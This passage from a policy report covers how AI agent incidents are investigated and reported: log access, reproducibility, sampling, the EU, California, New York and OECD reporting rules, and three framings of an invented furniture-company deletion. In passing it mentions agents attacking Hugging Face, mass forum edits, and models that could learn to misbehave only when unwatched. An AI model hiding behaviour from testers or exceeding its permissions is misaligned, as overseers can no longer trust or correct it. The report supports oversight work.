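Investigators should also say how uncertain their estimate of the incident rate is. If the furniture company knew only that it had lost records twice in a year, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one loss in four years to seven a year. Records of how often its database failed to answer would narrow that range much more than a count of losses would. Nobody seems to have tested any of these rules on AI incidents.

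### Can anyone investigate an agent properly?

AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to log and what to give investigators. In aviation, the airline owns the flight recorder, but regulators decide what it must record and investigators take it after a crash. A law could require AI developers to keep specified records, and Sidhu and colleagues recommend logs that show whether anyone has altered them. Investigators would still need access to trade secrets and users' private data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting some of an auditor's staff examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also recommends that serious incidents trigger a new review. The terms of such reviews should be set in advance, because otherwise the company can choose what a review covers, as OpenAI did when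 METR and Redwood reviewed the Hugging Face incident.

**An agent may not repeat its behaviour in a test**, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Aviation investigators can't repeat a crash, and they rely on recordings. AI investigators can also run the agent many times from the same starting point and count the failures, but they need the original version, settings and tool responses to do this.

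Failing to reproduce an incident is weak evidence that it was a fluke. If an agent misbehaved in 1% of runs, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs, so 300 runs without a failure suggest that the rate is below 1%. But a rate of one in a million would still produce about 2,000 failures in two billion runs. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* also warns that training could teach models to misbehave only when nobody is watching, in which case tests would make them look safer than they are.

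**Investigators could count every AI incident but study only some of them.** OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to one coding forum, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether such repeats are one incident or many. The most harmful incidents deserve a full investigation, and a random sample would do for the rest. Suppose a developer records 10,000 minor incidents in a year, and investigators study 100 chosen at random. If 20 have the same cause, that cause probably accounts for between 1,200 and 2,800 of the total. The developer should not choose the sample, because it has an interest in which cases look typical.

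### Does a no-blame inquiry protect the company?

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats Leveson's lesson that blame is "the enemy of safety". It recommends what the safety researcher and pilot Sidney Dekker calls a just culture, in which people can report problems without fear but remain accountable. It also acknowledges that Boeing developed a poor safety culture in an industry known for a good one, so a no-blame tradition does not guarantee a good safety culture.

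Critics can reasonably object that a rule meant to protect a frightened mechanic could also protect one of the world's richest companies, so employees and companies need different treatment. An AI board could promise not to share what employees tell it with their employer or prosecutors, while the company remained liable for the harm and faced penalties for late reports or missing logs. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the FRONTIER Act doesn't protect whistleblowers, although an earlier draft did.

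Separating safety from liability still allows prosecution. During the Grenfell inquiry, the attorney general promised that prosecutors would not use witnesses' own spoken evidence against them, but the police investigation continued and could use other evidence. The arrangement was slow because the police waited to complete their case until after the inquiry's final report, seven years after the fire. An AI board could reduce such delays by giving police and regulators the raw logs at the start and keeping only interviews confidential.

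Separation would also prevent a problem with the Australian review, whose forecast either side in a trial could quote. Under a rule like the American one, neither the company nor the people suing it could use the board's verdict as evidence. They would have to argue from the logs, the dated warnings and the precautions the company could have taken.

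## What should an AI incident report say?

Few AI incidents will get a full investigation. For most, the only official account will be the company's own report, and the questions on the reporting form will influence whether the incident looks like a fluke or part of a pattern.

### What the rules require in late 2026

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that develop the most advanced models, known as frontier models. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, offers a voluntary framework that governments can adopt.

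| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | What counts | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider, to national regulators | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches of EU law | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | Article 73 requires no publication |
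| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Developer, to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Reports go to officials |
| California | Frontier developers and members of the public, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; sooner if lives are in imminent danger | Catastrophic harm; loss of control that kills or injures; some deception of the developer | An annual anonymised summary, from 2027 |
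| New York, from January 2027 | Frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | Largely California's definition | An annual report on AI safety |
| OECD framework | Anyone | None | Actual harm; a separate category for events that could plausibly cause it | Entries in a public online monitor |

EU law arguably requires companies to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems before the rules that define those systems apply. The reporting duty, Article 73 of the AI Act, starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. Amendments to the Act took effect six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated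 products, but does not postpone Article 73.

The EU AI Act's reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, but people disagree about what it covers. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but that companies may not have to report future incidents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that the Act required a report OpenAI had filed by early September. The doubt may arise because the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the misbehaviour OpenAI disclosed in September happened during training or evaluation. The European Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

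California's 15-day reporting period runs from the discovery of the incident (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). California requires a report only when an incident has definitely happened, while New York will also require one when a company reasonably believes that it has (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

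A reporting deadline can't start until a company knows what happened. In the Medicare case, a deadline could have shortened only the 29 days between when OpenAI documented the breach and when it emailed Australia. But California's law would probably not have covered the breach, because nobody was hurt. Australia now plans its own reporting requirement.

### What the forms ask for

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the questions come from a voluntary code of practice, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarizes. California's questions are in the statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. The OECD's are in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025).

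| Does it ask for... | EU, high-risk | EU, general-purpose | California | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes? | Yes, likely cause first and root causes later | Yes, the chain of events first and a root cause analysis later | No | A choice from a list of ways the AI was involved |
| Corrective action? | Yes | Yes | No | Optional |
| Earlier warnings? | No | Partly: patterns in the company's own monitoring, such as near misses | No | No |
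| Chance of recurrence? | Only whether the company's risk assessment is still adequate | No | No | No |
| Similar events at other companies? | No | No | No | No |

California asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the company was using the model internally. New York amended its law largely to match California's wording, so its reports will probably look similar. Both states can accept a federal reporting standard, so if Congress created a form, it could replace theirs.

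The EU's nine-item list for general-purpose models is the most thorough. Developers can leave the root cause analysis out of the first report. They update the report every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. Letting the root cause analysis come later is sensible, because investigators often get the cause wrong in the first days, as they did after Chernobyl.

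Companies have no access to each other's incident records, but a regulator can compare their reports if the reports identify the parts that failed. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) argue for standard content in mandatory reports, which would make comparison easier. However, the draft EU form and the OECD framework ask for the AI system's name and version and have no field for the tools connected to it. In the invented case of the furniture company whose agent deleted 40,000 customers' order histories, the search tool was the part that other companies might also use.

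No AI law in the table would require that company to report anything. Cleaning up customer accounts is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the deletion did not cause the kind of harm that California's law requires. The company might have to report the lost personal data to a data protection regulator, but that report would mainly cover the data.

### Why one cause and one fix make an incident look isolated

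The 200 companies that use the furniture company's search tool lose customer records about 60 times a year between them. Suppose they report each loss on a form with one box for the cause and one for the remedy. If they blame an engineer on 30 forms, a slow database on 20 and the agent on ten, the search tool appears on none of them, and the regulator sees three small problems that all seem to have been solved.

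Each of these companies could be telling the truth. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a malfunction as the cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The same test, applied to every fact about the deletion, would count the slow database, the ambiguous search result, the agent's permission to delete accounts permanently and the engineer's approval as causes. It doesn't rank them, so a company that must enter a single cause can choose the one that is cheapest to fix.

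The draft guidance also gives providers a reason to blame the person using the system, because it excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". If the deletion fell under the Act and the system's provider called the approval an unexpected error, the provider might not have to report it. A regulator could answer that an engineer who approves hundreds of harmless batches will predictably stop looking closely, and the guidance does cover misuse that a company could reasonably foresee. But the regulator could make that argument only if someone told it about the incident.

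The actual forms are better than a form with only two boxes. The draft EU form asks for root causes in the plural, and the OECD's framework lets users tick several options, including "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error". But the OECD's list has no option for management decisions, so the furniture company's staff cuts would have to go under "other".

The working rules for investigators suggest most of the missing questions:

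- Which conditions had to hold for this to happen, and who can change each of them?
- What similar events or warnings did the company know about, and when?
- How many more such events does it expect in the next year, and on what assumptions?
- Which tools and suppliers were involved, and who else might use them?

These questions would take time to answer, so companies should not have to answer them within 72 hours. The answers could go in the final report, and regulators could ask for them only when an incident caused, or could have caused, serious harm.

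### Three summaries of the same facts

The furniture company could describe its incident to the public in at least three ways.

> **Freak error.** An unusual slowdown in our order database coincided with a routine clean-up of customer accounts yesterday evening. An AI agent wrongly marked 40,000 accounts as unused, and an engineer approved their deletion by mistake. Nothing on this scale has happened before. We apologise, and have reminded staff to check deletions carefully.

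> **Unavoidable product of the technology.** An AI agent deleted 40,000 customers' order histories yesterday evening after it misread the results from a slow database. An engineer checked the deletions and missed the mistake. AI agents make errors that nobody can fully predict, and reviewers will not catch them all. Incidents like this are inevitable wherever companies use agents.

> **Conditional account.** An AI agent deleted 40,000 customers' order histories yesterday evening because its search tool returns the same result when the database is slow as when an account has no orders. An engineer approved the deletions on a screen that did not show the total. We lost 12 accounts to the same mistake seven months ago. Without changes, the chance of another loss within a year is about 78%. By Friday, our head of engineering will make the search tool report errors and will block large deletions.

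Every statement in the freak-error summary is true. "Nothing on this scale has happened before" is accurate because the earlier deletion involved only 12 accounts, but a reader will probably take it to mean that there had been no similar incident.

| Summary | What a reader might ask for | Do the experiments support this? |
|---|---|---|
| Freak error | Compensation, and perhaps discipline for the engineer | Partly. News about single cases leads people to blame individuals, but people who know about a loss also tend to think somebody should have prevented it |
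| Unavoidable | Nothing, or a ban on agents that can delete records | Neither is clear. The gambling article about the brain, the closest comparison, did not lower support for regulation |
| Conditional | The named changes, and checks on other users of the tool | Yes, best of the three. Readers supported more safety measures after a crash report that described the road, and after an article on how companies design gambling machines |

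The evidence for the conditional account is still modest, because neither experiment isolated the effect of naming a condition that people could change, and neither was about AI.

A company has reasons to avoid the conditional account. Customers who learn about the 12 lost accounts will probably blame the furniture company more, as readers in the gambling experiment blamed the machines' designers. But the freak-error account is also risky. In Sulitzeanu-Kenan's experiment with an invented drug, people found an inquiry less credible when it cleared the government than when it criticized it. People may trust a company even less when it clears itself, especially if a journalist later finds out about the 12 lost accounts.

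To reduce the legal risk of being candid, the draft EU form states that submitting a report is not a conclusion that the AI system failed or caused the incident. Customers can still sue, but a company can describe likely causes without formally admitting fault.

### Words to weigh

Judging by the New Zealand experiment on "hazards" and "disasters", changing a single word probably matters less than changing the subject of the sentence or adding a cause. Companies and journalists should still avoid words that imply something they have not checked.

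"Acted without permission" is more precise than "rogue", and it leads the reader to ask what permission the agent had and who set it. In the furniture case, "rogue" would be wrong because the agent had permission to delete accounts and an engineer approved the batch.

"Glitch" suggests a brief, minor technical fault that may go away by itself. It could describe the slow database, but it is a poor word for a search tool that works as designed and will give the same misleading answer next time. "Accident" is accurate if it means only that nobody intended the harm, but many people also take it to mean that nobody could have prevented it. It's better to name the event, such as a deletion or a data breach.

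An incident report that calls AI incidents inevitable should say under what conditions. Perset and colleagues write that as AI spreads rapidly through economies and societies, "an increase in AI incidents is inevitable". This is plausible because more use creates more chances for something to go wrong, but it also depends on how fast AI becomes safer. If companies use AI ten times as much, the number of incidents will fall only if the rate of incidents per use drops by more than 90%. That is difficult but possible, and readers who see only "inevitable" may not realize that the rate can change.

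A company that calls an AI failure an "isolated incident" is making a claim about all the other times the system ran, so its report should say how many past runs it searched for similar behaviour, how it searched and what it found.

### Counts, rates and resignation

A count of incidents means little without the number of times people used the system. Suppose a developer's agents caused 10 reported incidents in one billion runs last year and 30 in ten billion runs this year. The number of incidents tripled, but the rate fell from 10 per billion runs to 3. The company will want to publicize the rate, and its critics will want to publicize the number. A good report gives both, because the rate shows whether the agents are getting safer and the number shows how much harm other people have to deal with.

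Better monitoring can raise the number of reported incidents even when the true number stays the same. If 50 incidents happened each year and the developer noticed 20% last year and 60% this year, its count would rise from 10 to 30. Reports should therefore record when a company changed how it looks for incidents. Otherwise, a company that improves its monitoring will appear to have become more dangerous, which gives companies a reason not to improve it.

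Frequent reports might also make people give up on prevention. OpenAI disclosed ten incidents in a month last autumn, and readers may come to see such news as normal, as NASA came to see falling foam. But the framing experiments mostly tested reactions to a single account, so they can't show how people react to repeated reports.

A report could reduce this risk by describing what has changed since the last similar incident. A sentence such as "The company promised in March to block large deletions and has not done so" gives readers somebody to hold responsible, while another description of a failed agent is only more bad news. Regulators could also group minor incidents into a regular summary and publish separate reports only for serious ones.

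Too many reports can also overwhelm regulators. In its draft guidance, the European Commission defends the focus on serious incidents as a way to filter out reports that need no action. But this also filters out near misses, which are often the only warnings. A short standard entry for each near miss, which software can sort by tool and supplier, would preserve these warnings without requiring officials to read thousands of long reports.

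### Confidential or public?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven dimensions along which reporting systems differ, starting with the policy goal. The goal affects how confidential reports should be, because engineers need candid reports to learn from, while holding companies to account requires reports that people outside the company and the regulator can read.

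The argument for confidentiality is that people report more when they have less to lose. American pilots and controllers can report near misses to a system run by NASA rather than the FAA, and NASA removes names before publishing the reports. Confidentiality also protects victims' private data and keeps attackers from learning about a weakness before anyone has fixed it. If the furniture company published the exact flaw in its search tool on the first day, somebody could exploit it to slow down the databases of other companies that use the tool.

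CalMatters (2025) reports that under California's law, the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and companies can have trade secrets removed even from the versions that legislators and the governor receive. New York's law expands access to incident reports, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a statement on behalf of the bill's sponsor.

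The argument for publication is that a regulator may not know who else needs the warning. Together, the 200 companies in the example lose records about five times a month. A warning after one month would prevent about 55 of the 60 losses in the first year if every company acted on it at once. A regulator could send the warning privately if it had a list of everyone who used the tool, but it probably doesn't have one. An anonymised annual summary would arrive too late and might not name the tool.

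Publication also lets outsiders notice what a company has left out, such as the edits that OpenAI's agents made to the German coding forum.

As a compromise, a regulator could publish the date, the type of harm, the tools involved, the conditions and the promised changes, but withhold the names of employees and victims. It could also keep details of a weakness secret until there is a fix, up to a fixed limit such as the 90 days that security researchers often give software makers. Without a limit, a company that never fixed the weakness could keep it secret indefinitely.
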